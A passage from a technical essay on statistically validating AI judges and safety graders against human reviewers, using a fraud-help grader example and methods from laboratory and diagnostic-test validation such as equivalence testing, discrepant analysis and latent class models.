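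Raw agreement, the share of items that the judge and humans label the same, can be high simply because one label is common. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), the median expert rating for fluency was 5 out of 5 on 86% of the summaries, so a judge that always answered 5 would agree with the experts 86% of the time. The two real judges matched the experts on only 13% and 25% of summaries, although their unrounded scores carried some information about which summaries the experts preferred. The fraud grader agrees with the panel on 93% of the 400 replies, but a grader that never flagged anything would agree on 70%.

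Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but someone still has to decide how close two kappas must be to count as equivalent. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behaviour, reports a kappa of 0.71 between its judge and human annotators and 0.76 between the annotators themselves. It concludes that the judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another, because the two values are within 0.05. But the human kappa comes from only 90 comparisons, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly ±0.14. The judge could be noticeably worse than a human annotator, or slightly better.

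### What a non-significant difference leaves open

McNemar's test is the usual significance test for paired yes-or-no labels. It ignores the items on which both methods agree and checks whether the disagreements split evenly. For the fraud grader, the calculation is

(16 − 12)² / (16 + 12) = 0.57

which gives a p-value of about 0.45. If the grader and the panel were equally inclined to flag replies, a split at least this uneven would occur about 45% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with no difference, but it is also compatible with a difference of two or three points.

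Menschikov, Iskornev and colleagues (2026), in *PersonalAI 2.0*, treated results of this kind as evidence of equivalence. Their system answers questions by searching a network of stored facts, and an AI judge marks each answer as correct or incorrect. To validate the judge, three people independently marked 1,500 answers. These were the answers that two versions of the system and a rival, HippoRAG 2, gave to 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The three markers did not know which system had written each answer, and they agreed closely with one another.

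The researchers ran McNemar's test on each of the 15 groups of 100 answers and found a significant difference in only one. None of the five tests for HippoRAG 2 was significant, and they describe the judge's evaluations of that system as "statistically equivalent" to the human annotators'. Yet on one of those five benchmarks, the humans accepted six answers that the judge rejected and rejected two that it accepted. The published 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.4 to 9.4 percentage points, so the judge might have been nine points too strict. That is as large as the average gain the paper reports for its own system on its two best benchmarks.

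Ten of the 15 tests were run on groups with five or fewer disagreements between the judge and the humans. That partly reflects well on the judge, but it also means that those tests could not have found a significant difference. Even if five disagreements all go the same way, the exact p-value is 0.0625, so a significant result requires at least six.

The judge was stricter than the humans in 14 of the 15 groups. Across all 1,500 answers, it accepted 15 that the humans rejected and rejected 54 that they accepted, so its acceptance rate was 2.6 percentage points lower. McNemar's test on these totals gives a p-value of about 0.000003. The answers are not independent, because the three systems answered the same questions, but the p-value would still be about 0.007 if each question counted only once. Menschikov and colleagues mention this strictness and suggest that it makes their results conservative.

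The same totals would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points. Even if each question counts only once, the 90% interval for the difference is about 1.0 to 4.2 points, so the judge does differ from the humans, but only slightly. If the researchers had set that margin in advance and pooled their data, they could have made a better case for their judge than they did with 14 non-significant results.

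Strictness would also do little harm to comparisons between systems if the judge were equally strict with all of them, but its strictness may have varied. On the HotpotQA benchmark, one version of PersonalAI 2.0 scored six points higher than HippoRAG 2 when humans graded the answers, but only two points higher when the judge did. With 100 questions, this four-point difference between the humans and the judge could be due to chance.

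### Choosing the margin

The company should base the margin on the smallest change it would act on. Suppose it would delay a new chatbot version if the rate of usable help rose by 10 points. The grader could create a false rise by flagging too few replies from the old version and too many from the new one. If each error is below 5 points, the false rise will be below 10. The company therefore needs a margin of 5 points, or 3 if it would act on a rise of 6.

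Using a conventional margin skips this reasoning. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) describes 0.01 as typical for responses on a scale from 0 to 1. For the fraud company, a margin of 1 point would be stricter than the decision requires and would make the study far more expensive. The same margin might be much too loose for a grader that estimates how often a chatbot gives out bomb-making instructions.

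As with the rest of its written claim, the company has to fix the margin before it sees the labels.

### Two one-sided tests on 400 replies

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the methods differ by at least the margin and requiring evidence against that assumption. The standard procedure is two one-sided tests (TOST). With a margin of 5 points, the first test checks whether the data rule out a grader flag rate 5 or more points below the panel's, and the second checks whether they rule out one 5 or more points above it. The company can claim equivalence only if both tests succeed.

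The difference in the sample is 16 − 12 = 4 replies out of 400, or 1.0 point. Its standard error, the typical size of its random error, is

√(12 + 16 − 4²/400) / 400 = 0.0132, or 1.32 points

The result is 6 points (4.5 standard errors) above the lower margin of −5 and 4 points (3.0 standard errors) below the upper margin. Both distances exceed the 1.645 standard errors required for a one-sided test at the 5% level, so the grader passes.

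The 90% confidence interval gives the same answer:

1.0 ± 1.645 × 1.32 = −1.2 to 3.2 points

If the whole interval lies inside the margins, both tests succeed. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% chance of error in one tail. The total risk of falsely claiming equivalence doesn't exceed 5%, since the true difference can't lie beyond both margins at once.

With a margin of 3 points, the grader fails the equivalence test because the interval extends to 3.2. The interval also includes zero, so the result is inconclusive and doesn't show that the rates differ by more than 3 points. A larger sample might settle it. If the company had labelled 40,000 replies in the same proportions, McNemar's test would show a highly significant difference, but the grader would easily pass the equivalence test at 3 points.

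### How equal rates can hide wrong labels

As in the grader's first trial, the flag rates are nearly equal even though some labels are wrong. The grader and the panel disagree on 28 of the 400 replies, or 7%, but their flag rates differ by only 1 percentage point because the grader alone flags 16 of those replies and the panel alone flags the other 12.

A much worse grader could pass the same test. If it flagged 60 of the 120 replies that the panel flagged and 60 others, its flag rate would match the panel's 30%. The 90% interval for the difference would run from −4.5 to 4.5 points, inside the 5-point margin, even though the grader missed half of the replies that the panel flagged. An equivalent flag rate therefore supports the company's use of the grader only for estimating how often the chatbot helps fraudsters. Even that estimate might be wrong for a new chatbot version that writes different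 kinds of replies, because the grader's misses and extra flags might no longer cancel out.

Using the grader to withhold replies requires testing its individual labels. The company's written claim allows the grader to miss at most 15% of the replies that the panel labels as usable help. The grader missed 12 of 120, or 10%, but the 95% upper limit is just under 16%, so the company has not yet shown that the grader meets the claim. At the same miss rate, showing this would take about 160 replies that the panel labels as usable help, or roughly 530 replies in all. The company also has to check whether the grader or the panel was right in each of the 28 disagreements before counting them all as grader errors.

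### Equivalence or non-inferiority

The claim about missed replies is a non-inferiority claim because it limits the error in only one direction. A grader wouldn't be rejected for missing fewer replies than expected, so a single one-sided test is enough. The food laboratories' limit on the relative level of detection is also one-sided, so a kit that detects lower levels of contamination than the culture method passes.

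When a grader's flag rate is used as a measurement, it needs to be equivalent to the human rate. The company may release a bad version of its chatbot if the grader flags too little fraud, or hold back a good version if it flags too much.

In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for judges that replace one annotator on a panel. They usually prefer non-inferiority tests, because an equivalence test would reject a judge that made the panel more consistent, even if the judge captured the annotators' shared view better than a typical person. But they recommend equivalence tests for studying how people disagree, because an unusually consistent judge would hide that variation.

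A grader could show non-inferiority on misses by flagging every reply, so the company also needs a limit on false alarms. The fraud grader flags 16 of the 280 replies that the panel passes, or 5.7%. The 95% upper confidence bound is below 9%, so the grader would meet a limit of 10%.

### Numerical scores

For scores, the simplest method is to subtract the human score from the judge's score on each item. The average of these differences is the bias. Their standard deviation shows how much the error varies from item to item, and the range

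bias ± 1.96 × standard deviation

should contain about 95% of the differences if they roughly follow a bell curve. The ends of this range are the Bland-Altman limits, after the statisticians J. M. Bland and D. G. Altman. A plot of the differences against the average score also shows whether the error grows at one end of the scale.

In the six severity scores above, the differences are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2. The bias is 1.5 points and the standard deviation is 0.55, so the limits are about 0.4 and 2.6. If the company can accept errors of at most 2 points on a single reply, the grader fails, despite its correlation of 0.98. The company could subtract 1.5 from every score, but it would then have a new judge to test. Limits based on six replies are also very imprecise. The standard error of each limit is about 1.7 times the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of replies,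 so using 100 replies would make the limits about four times as precise.

Food laboratories use a related check, the accuracy profile, for methods that count bacteria. They repeatedly test samples at several contamination levels with both the new method and the reference method. For each level, they calculate the difference between the two methods' medians and a range around it in which future results should fall. The new method passes if this range stays within the acceptability limits at every level.

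NMKL's 2022 protocol for NordVal works through an example with six levels and five repeats per level. It uses logarithms of the counts, on which a limit of ±0.5 means that one count may be about three times the other. The range at each level is

bias ± T × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where s is the new method's combined standard deviation, 0.134, n is the number of repeats, and T is a factor from a statistical table. With T = 1.71, the range is the bias plus or minus 0.25. The bias varies from −0.22 to 0.08 across the six levels, so the range comes closest to a limit at the fourth level, where it extends from −0.47 to 0.03. The method passes.

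The protocol calls this an 80% interval, but 1.71 is the two-sided factor for 90%. The factor for 80% is 1.32, which would narrow the range to plus or minus 0.19. The mistake makes the test stricter, and the method would pass either way. The protocol's example of a trial across laboratories uses the correct 80% factor for its sample, 1.41. Anyone who copies the procedure for a judge should decide what share of future results the range has to cover.

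For the fraud grader, the levels would be degrees of severity. The five repeats at each level should be five different replies, for the same reason that the 60 borderline samples had to be different replies.

### When a noisy reference widens the limits

NMKL's protocol relaxes the limits when the reference culture method is noisy, because a new method can't be expected to agree with the reference more closely than repeat reference results agree with each other. If the range crosses a limit and the reference method's standard deviation is above 0.125, the laboratory replaces the ±0.5 limits with plus or minus four times that standard deviation.

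In the protocol's example, the reference method has a combined standard deviation of 0.256, mostly because its results scatter widely at the lowest level. If the new method had failed, the 2022 version would have widened the limits to ±1.02, so one count could have been ten times the other and still been accepted. NMKL's June 2026 version allows widening only up to a standard deviation of 0.25, which the example's reference results slightly exceed. Above 0.25, the laboratory should look for the cause of the scatter and correct it if possible, and it may repeat the experiment.

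Without a cap, this rule would be dangerous to use with human reviewers because the company controls how noisy their scores are. Hasty or badly trained reviewers would make the test easier for the grader to pass. If the reviewers' severity scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the rule would set the limits at ±6 on a scale from 0 to 10. A grader that gave every reply a 5 would never be more than 5 points off, so it would pass.

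Some tests for AI judges also become more lenient when humans disagree more. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) counts a judge as human-like if its average kappa with human raters is within one standard deviation of the human average. The human raters agreed closely, with an average kappa of 0.80, and the judges that passed scored between 0.78 and 0.82. The band would have been wider if the raters had been less uniform. In the test by Omar and colleagues, the permitted loss of agreement grows as humans disagree more. Their simulations showed that a judge answering at random could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so they advise using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. For the fraud grader, it is safer to keep the margin as it is and improve the panel.

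### Equivalence tests in AI research

Some AI researchers already use TOST properly. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a study of judges' biases, uses it to check that altering texts, for example by making them wordier, had not changed their quality. Three annotators rated each of 250 pairs on a five-point scale where 3 meant equal quality. Ordinary significance tests found no difference, but the paper points out that this is not evidence of equivalence. It applies TOST with a margin of 0.30 points, chosen in advance, and all eight comparisons pass.

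He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, applied TOST to Krippendorff's alpha, the agreement measure used earlier for the reviewers. They calculated alpha for a group of people, replaced one person at a time with GPT-4o mini, and tested whether alpha stayed the same within a set margin. They based the margin on the difference in alpha between two separate human groups, and repeated the calculation on 300 random resamples of the items.

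| | MovieLens (film ratings) | PolitiFact (truth of statements) |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, humans only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by the model | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Average margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Larger p-value, model | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| Larger p-value, random labels | 0.505 | 0.092 |

Equivalence requires both one-sided p-values to be below 0.05. The model met this standard on MovieLens but not on PolitiFact. The researchers think this is because checking facts takes more knowledge than rating films. They may be right, but an average change in alpha from 0.098 to 0.100 is hardly evidence that the model rated differently from people. The failure shows only that the test could not establish equivalence.

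The PolitiFact test could barely distinguish a good substitute from a useless one. Random labels came closer to passing than the model did, and they lowered alpha by only 0.008, well within the average margin. One reason is that the group had 43 people, so replacing one had little effect. The people also agreed only slightly better than chance, so random labels could not lower their agreement much.

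The p-value formula also treats the resampled alphas as if they were independent observations, so a researcher can lower the p-value by drawing more resamples without collecting any new ratings. On MovieLens, the p-values tended to fall as the number of resamples rose. For the fraud grader, the company should resample the replies many times but read the 90% interval directly from the spread of the results. More resamples then make the interval more stable without narrowing it.

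*When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck*, an audit presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, takes this approach with margins fixed in advance. It examines whether technical choices change measurements of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Using only the most probable answers that a provider's interface returns changed the measured error by at most 0.00006, far inside the margin of 0.02. Three other comparisons, on 198 questions with a margin of 0.015, were inconclusive. In one of them, the interval excluded zero, which showed the direction of the difference but not whether it was small enough to ignore. The audit doesn't compare AI with human raters, but a test of a judge could likewise find that it is equivalent, that it is not equivalent, or that there is too little data to decide.

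### How many replies, and which ones

The required sample depends mainly on the margin and on how often the two methods disagree. If their true flag rates are equal, the number of replies for an 80% chance of passing is approximately

n = 8.6 × share of replies with different labels / margin²

With 7% disagreement, this gives about 240 replies for a margin of 5 points, 670 for 3 points and 6,000 for 1 point. If the grader's true flag rate is 1 point higher than the panel's, a margin of 3 points requires about 1,080. The 400 replies were enough for a 5-point margin but too few for a 3-point margin.

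A test of missed replies can require a much larger sample, because only the replies that the panel flags count. If usable help appeared in 2% of replies, the panel would have to read about 8,000 to find 160 cases. The company could oversample replies from risky conversations, as long as it weights the results back to the real proportions when it estimates rates.

NMKL requires a separate accuracy profile for each food category, and the fraud grader shows why. Here is how the 28 disagreements might divide among its three topics:

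| Topic | Replies | Panel only | Grader only | Difference in flag rate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake shops | 150 | 1 | 10 | 6.0 points | 2.5 to 9.5 |
| Bank messages | 130 | 2 | 5 | 2.3 points | −1.0 to 5.6 |
| Rental listings | 120 | 9 | 1 | −6.7 points | −10.9 to −2.4 |

The grader passes overall at 5 points but fails in every topic. It flags too many fake shops and too few rental listings, and the errors cancel only because the sample contains similar numbers of each. If the next test set had twice as many rental requests, the grader would underestimate the problem. To claim equivalence for each topic, the company needs a large enough sample in every one. If all three topics must pass, the company doesn't have to correct for running three tests, but a good grader is more likely to fail at least one of them.

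It also helps to report results by how closely the reviewers agreed, as He and colleagues did for the commit messages. On one criterion, all six raters gave the same score to only 21% of the messages.

The calculations so far also assume that the 400 replies are independent, but replies that share a source can share errors, as in the panels. Suppose the 400 came from only 40 requests, with ten replies to each. A common correction divides the number of replies by

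1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of replies per request and ρ is the correlation between errors on replies to the same request. With ρ = 0.4, the 400 replies carry only as much information as 87 independent ones. The 90% interval widens to between −3.7 and 5.7 points, and the grader no longer passes at 5.

Repeated labels cause the same problem. The 180 comparisons between judge and humans in *EUDAIMONIA* cover only 90 items. Two people labelled each item, so each of the judge's verdicts counts twice. The company can avoid this by comparing the grader's verdict on each reply once, with the panel's majority label, and by drawing one reply from each of 400 different requests. If it must use several replies per request, it should resample whole requests when it calculates the interval, to keep related replies together.

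## Settling disagreements between judge and humans

Of the 400 replies in the comparison, the fraud grader alone flagged 16 and the panel alone flagged 12. The panel may be wrong in some of these 28 disagreements. Laboratories have a similar problem when a kit and the culture method disagree, and ISO specifies which results they must check with a further test.

### ISO's table of agreements and deviations

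ISO calls this further test of a suspected positive "confirmation". The laboratory might, for instance, grow the bacterium from the sample. In a paired study, the laboratory needs to confirm a positive only if the kit alone found it. The table shows this rule applied to the fraud grader. The company asks adjudicators, experienced reviewers who were not on the panel, to check the grader's 16 extra flags, and they uphold 10.

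| Panel (reference) | Grader (alternative) | Confirmation | Classification | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | Not needed | Positive agreement (PA) | 108 |
| − | − | Not needed | Negative agreement (NA) | 264 |
| + | − | Not needed | Negative deviation (ND): the alternative missed it | 12 |
| − | + | + | Positive deviation (PD) | 10 |
| − | + | − | False positive of the alternative (FP) | 6 |

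Three formulas summarise the results:

Sensitivity of the alternative = (PA + PD) / (PA + ND + PD)

Sensitivity of the reference = (PA + ND) / (PA + ND + PD)

Relative trueness = (PA + NA + FP) / all samples

The grader's sensitivity is 118/130, or 90.8%, and the panel's is 120/130, or 92.3%. Relative trueness is 378/400, or 94.5%.

Relative trueness is easy to misread because it counts the grader's six false positives as agreements. It does this because a kit's result is considered to match the culture method's once confirmation shows that the kit's positive was false. In certificate No. 055, for example, the kit had a false positive on a surface sample, but its relative trueness was still 100%. ISO also requires a false positive ratio, which divides the false positives by all the negatives after confirmation. The grader's ratio is 6/270, or 2.2%, and the company should report it next to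 the relative trueness.

### Checking the panel's flags and the agreements

The laboratory checks a positive result that only the kit gives, but if only the culture method gives a positive, it counts a miss by the kit without further testing. This stricter treatment of the kit is largely justified because the culture method gives the analyst the organism itself, and both methods started from the same broth, whereas a majority vote by a human panel provides no such proof.

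Suppose the adjudicators also read the 12 replies that only the panel flagged and find four of them harmless, then read the 264 replies that neither the judge nor the panel flagged and find usable help in 13.

| What the adjudicators have checked | Harmful replies | Grader's sensitivity | Panel's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies flagged only by the grader | 130 | 118/130 = 90.8% | 120/130 = 92.3% |
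| Replies flagged only by the panel as well | 126 | 118/126 = 93.7% | 116/126 = 92.1% |
| Replies that neither flagged as well | 139 | 118/139 = 84.9% | 116/139 = 83.5% |

Checking the replies that only the panel flagged puts the grader ahead. Checking the replies that both passed keeps the grader ahead but lowers both sensitivity estimates by almost nine percentage points, because the grader and the panel had missed the same 13 harmful replies. Checking only the disagreements can therefore show which of the two finds more harmful replies, but not how many they both miss.

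The grader's lead is also tiny. It found 10 harmful replies that the panel missed, and the panel found 8 that the grader missed. If the two were equally sensitive, a split at least this uneven would occur about 80% of the time. The grader raised 6 false alarms in these disagreements and the panel raised 4, so each made 14 errors in total.

ISO's table for unpaired studies suits AI judges better. A positive culture from one portion can't prove that the other portion contained the bacterium, so the table includes entries for cases where the kit and the culture agree but further testing shows that the kit was wrong.

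### The dispute over discrepant analysis

Medical laboratories have argued for decades about whether to retest only the disagreements, a practice known as discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. In *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, Hadgu (1996) criticised its use in evaluating DNA tests for chlamydia. The practice makes sensitivity and specificity look better than they are, even when the test that settles the disagreements is perfect.

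The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) shows the problem with an example of 220 people, 51 of whom have the condition. The new test detects 44 of the 51, a sensitivity of 86.3%. It agrees with an older, imperfect test on 211 people, or 95.9%. The researchers then run a perfect third test on the nine disagreements, and it matches the new test on eight. If they correct the older test's results accordingly, agreement rises to 99.5%. The new test now appears to detect 45 of 46 cases, or 97.8%, which is about 12 points too high. Both tests are wrong on seven of the 211 people on whom they agree, but the researchers don't retest any of the 211.

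Such a correction can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. The FDA notes that even settling the disagreements by coin flip would improve the apparent agreement. For the fraud grader, coin flips would raise apparent agreement with the panel from 93% to 96.5% on average.

Some researchers have defended discrepant analysis. Culture misses some chlamydia infections, so when a better DNA test detects them, they are wrongly counted as false positives. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* compared the bias with and without the retests. With the retests, the bias in the DNA test's estimated specificity was small and generally less than when culture alone was the reference standard. However, the sensitivity estimate depended critically on whether culture's specificity was exactly 100% or slightly lower.

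Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, take a middle position. Discrepant analysis never lowers the estimates, but the original estimates may be too low, so either set can be closer to the truth. Researchers can't tell which is closer without testing some of the agreements. This weakens the defence for AI judges in particular, since human reviewers sometimes flag harmless text.

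Laboratories still differ in whether they change their reported results after investigating disagreements. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a third test agreed with the new system in 55 of 86 disagreements, but the researchers did not use it to change any result. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* investigated 62 disagreements, left 34 unresolved, and then reported a higher agreement figure.

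AI researchers have adopted the practice too. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash look for unsupported statements in summaries from two benchmarks. When either model disagreed with the benchmark's human label, two of the researchers reviewed the summary and could replace the label. Measured against the new labels, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on the smaller benchmark rose by about 4 points and Gemini's by about 9.

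Several features of the design favoured the models. The reviewers saw the models' written reasons, while the human label came without any. If the reviewers could not agree, a vote of five decided the label, and the two models cast two of the votes. FDA warns against building the reference from the results of the test under evaluation. On the larger benchmark, the researchers reviewed only 100 of 242 disputed summaries and assumed the rest would turn out similarly. They also accepted every label on which the humans and both models had agreed, more than 80% of each benchmark. Some of the original labels were probably wrong, but the study can't show how accurate the models are.

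### A fairer review

The company needs to review both kinds of disagreement and a random sample of the agreements. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate a method for this with an invented example, in which a new test and an imperfect reference test sort 3,000 specimens into four groups: both positive, both negative, and the two kinds of disagreement. A perfect but expensive third test then checks 200 specimens from each group. The researchers calculate the share of each group that is truly positive and weight it by the group's size. They estimate the new test's sensitivity at 95.6%, compared with 90% when measured against the imperfect reference. This method uses the third test 800 times, while a simple random sample would need about 1,450 for the same precision.

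For the fraud grader, the adjudicators could read all 28 disagreements, 50 of the 108 replies that both flagged, and 100 of the 264 that both passed. Suppose they uphold all 50 joint flags and find usable help in five of the 100 joint passes. At that rate, about 13 of the 264 replies would be harmful. With only 100 replies checked, the true number could be roughly 6 to 26, which would put the grader's sensitivity between about 78% and 89%. Reading more of the joint passes would narrow this range.

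If the company only wants to know whether the grader or the panel is more sensitive, the adjudicators can skip the replies both passed and read only the 136 that at least one flagged. Harmful replies that both missed add the same amount to the denominators of both sensitivities, so the ratio of the two is 118/116 however many there are.

The adjudicators should see the request and the reply but not the labels, the reasons for them or who gave them. The company should mix disputed replies with undisputed ones in random order, because adjudicators who knew that a reply was disputed might look harder for something wrong with it. They also need the option to say that either label is defensible. FDA considers it wrong to discard unclear results from a test, and suggests calculating the figures twice, counting those results first as positive and then as negative. The company can treat the adjudicators'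 unclear cases the same way.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used part of this design to compare an inexpensive AI judge called JEV with GPT-6. In a subset of 990 items, blinded human adjudicators checked every benchmark label that either judge disputed. On 69 disputed items from JudgeBench, a benchmark with objectively correct answers, the adjudicators sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on one. This is strong evidence that GPT-6 was the better judge on those items, but it doesn't give either judge's overall accuracy.

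All of these calculations assume that the adjudicators are right. According to FDA, a third test provides little or no usable information about the new test unless the third test is itself a reference standard, meaning the best available method. Three more people with the same training as the panel would probably repeat its mistakes, so the adjudicators should have something the panel lacked, such as experience in investigating fraud or time to check whether a described payment trick would work. Laboratories also validate confirmation procedures, under part 6 of the ISO series, and may use a new procedure only on bacteria taken from the types of growth plate used in its validation study.

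Regrading by a stronger AI model may not settle a disagreement between judge and human. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), GPT-5.5 regraded 25 proofs that three AI judges had passed and a human had failed, without seeing the earlier grades. Its grade matched the human's on 15 proofs and the judges' on 10. Some disputes were about the grading rules, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it, and greater mathematical ability does not resolve those.

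Rerunning the original judge is worse. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes a small model that accepted 78.6% of wrong answers on one benchmark, and a majority vote over repeated runs would make such a model accept them even more often.

### Reporting agreement with an imperfect reference

When there is no reference standard, FDA advises against the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity". It uses "positive percent agreement" for the share of the comparison test's positives that the new test also finds, and "negative percent agreement" for the same share of negatives. The arithmetic is the same, but these names don't imply that the comparison test is right.

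The grader's positive percent agreement with the panel is 108/120, or 90.0% (95% confidence interval 83% to 94%). Its negative percent agreement is 264/280, or 94.3% (95% confidence interval 91% to 97%). The company should publish these figures with the original two-by-two table and a description of the panel. It can list the adjudicators' findings separately, but should not use them to change the table.

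Agreement figures also depend on how common the condition is. In the FDA's example, positive percent agreement is 90.9%, but it would have been 76.8% if the same two tests had been compared in a study with four times as many healthy people. With more healthy people, a larger share of the older test's positives are false, and the new test rightly disagrees with most of them. The fraud grader could likewise appear to get worse if the company moved from fraud-related requests to ordinary conversations, where a larger share of the panel's flags might be mistakes.

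### Estimating accuracy without a correct label

A latent class model estimates how accurate several raters are without anyone knowing the correct labels. It assumes that each reply belongs to one of two hidden classes, harmful or harmless, and looks for the error rates that best explain the pattern of answers. If p is the share of harmful replies, and each rater i has sensitivity Sᵢ and specificity Cᵢ, the chance that three raters all flag a reply is

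p × S₁ × S₂ × S₃ + (1 − p) × (1 − C₁) × (1 − C₂) × (1 − C₃)

Each of the other seven combinations of answers has a similar formula. The eight probabilities must add up to 1, so the data provide seven independent numbers, just enough to estimate the seven unknowns: p, three sensitivities and three specificities. Two raters would provide only three numbers for five unknowns, so the company needs a third source of labels in addition to the grader and the panel's majority label.

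The formula multiplies the raters' probabilities because it assumes conditional independence. Under this assumption, one rater missing a harmful reply doesn't make another rater more likely to miss it, and the same holds for false alarms on harmless replies. If two raters each miss 20% of harmful replies, they will both miss 4% of them when their misses are independent, but 20% when they always miss the same ones. When misses overlap this much, the model may classify many of the shared misses as harmless and overestimate both raters' sensitivity.

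Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated this for four medical tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. They fitted the independent model to 504,000 simulated datasets. The model typically overestimated the sensitivity of the two related tests, with a median error of about 9 percentage points, and in some settings by almost 40.

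The usual checks of the model's fit identified the related pair only 10–12% of the time, and wrongly flagged the two unrelated tests in about half of the cases or more. Researchers can add a term for the dependence, but they need to know beforehand which tests are related. Different models can also fit the same data equally well and still give very different accuracy estimates, so the FDA recommends reporting results from several.

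Independence is hard to defend for AI judges because models often learn from the same material. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops this assumption and shows that the models' answers alone then can't determine their accuracy. With some outside evidence about the models' error rates, researchers can still calculate a range for the share of harmful replies. The company would have to get that evidence from the adjudicated sample, so it would still need adjudication if it used a latent class model.

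### A kit's results before and after confirmation

Confirmation also affects which performance figures a user can rely on. NordVal International's certificate No. 055 reports the kit's *Salmonella* results before and after confirmation for the ten participants whose data counted in the interlaboratory trial.

| Samples | Kit before confirmation | Kit after confirmation | Culture method |
|---|---|---|---|
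| No *Salmonella* | 14 of 80 positive | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Low dose | 39 of 80 positive | 33 of 80 | 33 of 80 |
| High dose | 80 of 80 positive | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

The certificate gives the kit's specificity as 100%, calculated after confirmation. Before confirmation it was 66/80, or 82.5%. One participant had eight of the 14 false alarms, and without that participant the unconfirmed figure would be about 92%. The kit was positive on all 24 of that participant's samples, so its unconfirmed results could not distinguish contaminated chicken from clean chicken. After confirmation, that participant's results matched the culture method exactly. NordVal International does not explain what went wrong.

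The certified specificity therefore applies to the kit and the confirmation step together. A factory that discarded food after every unconfirmed positive would waste far more than expected from the certified specificity.

If a person reads each reply that a safety grader flags before the company withholds it, most of the grader's false alarms may do no harm. But if the grader withholds replies by itself, each false alarm keeps an acceptable reply from a user. The company therefore can't validate the grader with human review in place and then rely on those figures when it runs the grader alone.

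Suppose the grader catches 85% of harmful replies and flags 2% of harmless ones. If 100 of 10,000 ordinary replies are harmful, it would flag 85 of those and 198 harmless ones. If every flagged reply were withheld without review, about 70% of the withheld replies would be harmless. Reviewing them first would require someone to read all 283 while the users waited.

Reviewing flags can't recover the 15 harmful replies the grader passed. It may add misses, because reviewers sometimes clear a reply they should have withheld. If they wrongly cleared 5% of the harmful replies they saw, combined sensitivity would fall from 85% to about 81%. The company should report the grader's results before and after review, as the certificate does for the kit.

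### Showing that a judge is better than its reference

An AI judge may be better than the people it replaces, but comparing it only with those people can't show this, because every disagreement counts against it. The FDA notes that poor agreement can mean the new test is better or worse than the old one, and no statistical method can determine which. The company needs evidence from neither the judge nor the human panel.

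Sometimes the disputed object itself provides that evidence. *Automated Scoring of Chromogenic Media for Detection of Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus* compared image-analysis software with technologists who examined culture plates for a drug-resistant bacterium. When they disagreed, a supervisor or laboratory director looked at the image again. On some plates, the technologist had missed a colony that the software had found. A visible colony is good evidence that the software was right, but reviewing only the disagreements can't reveal colonies that both missed.

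To check the fraud grader, the company could hide complete scam messages in long transcripts. Because the company knows where the messages are, any message the panel overlooks is a mistake by the panel. If the grader finds more of them than the panel does without raising more false alarms, it is better at detecting complete scam messages. This would not show that it is also better at deciding whether a vague letter about a deposit counts as usable help.

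To answer that question, the company has to construct a better reference. FDA allows an expert panel to do this by setting criteria independently of the new test's results, ideally before anyone collects a specimen. The company could ask fraud investigators to write the criteria, then give them as much time as they need to label a random sample of replies. The judge would then be better than the panel if its labels were closer to the investigators' labels than the panel's majority labels were. If the investigators themselves disagree on many borderline replies, the company can claim superiority only for the clearer ones.

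It would also need a much larger study. If the 10-to-8 split in the 400 replies reflects a real difference, the company would need about 14,000 replies to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and would have to settle nearly 1,000 disagreements.

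## Tests of whether a judge can replace a human annotator

Showing that the fraud grader is better than its panel would take thousands of replies, but the company may only want to know whether the grader could do the job of one reviewer. AI researchers have developed tests for this, and several recent benchmarks use them to justify their judges. The tests measure whether a judge agrees with people about as well as another person would, whereas laboratories set a fixed margin.

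### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. For the fraud panel, with reviewers A, B and C, the test works like this:

1. Leave out reviewer A. For each reply, the grader's score is the share of the remaining reviewers who chose the same label as the grader. A's score is the share who chose the same label as A.
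2. Calculate ρᶠ, the share of replies on which the grader scores at least as high as A, and ρʰ, the share on which A scores at least as high as the grader. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether ρᶠ is greater than ρʰ − ε, where ε is an allowance for the lower cost of the grader.
4. Repeat this for B and C, and correct for having run three tests.
5. Calculate the winning rate ω, the share of reviewers the grader beats. The grader passes if ω is at least 0.5.

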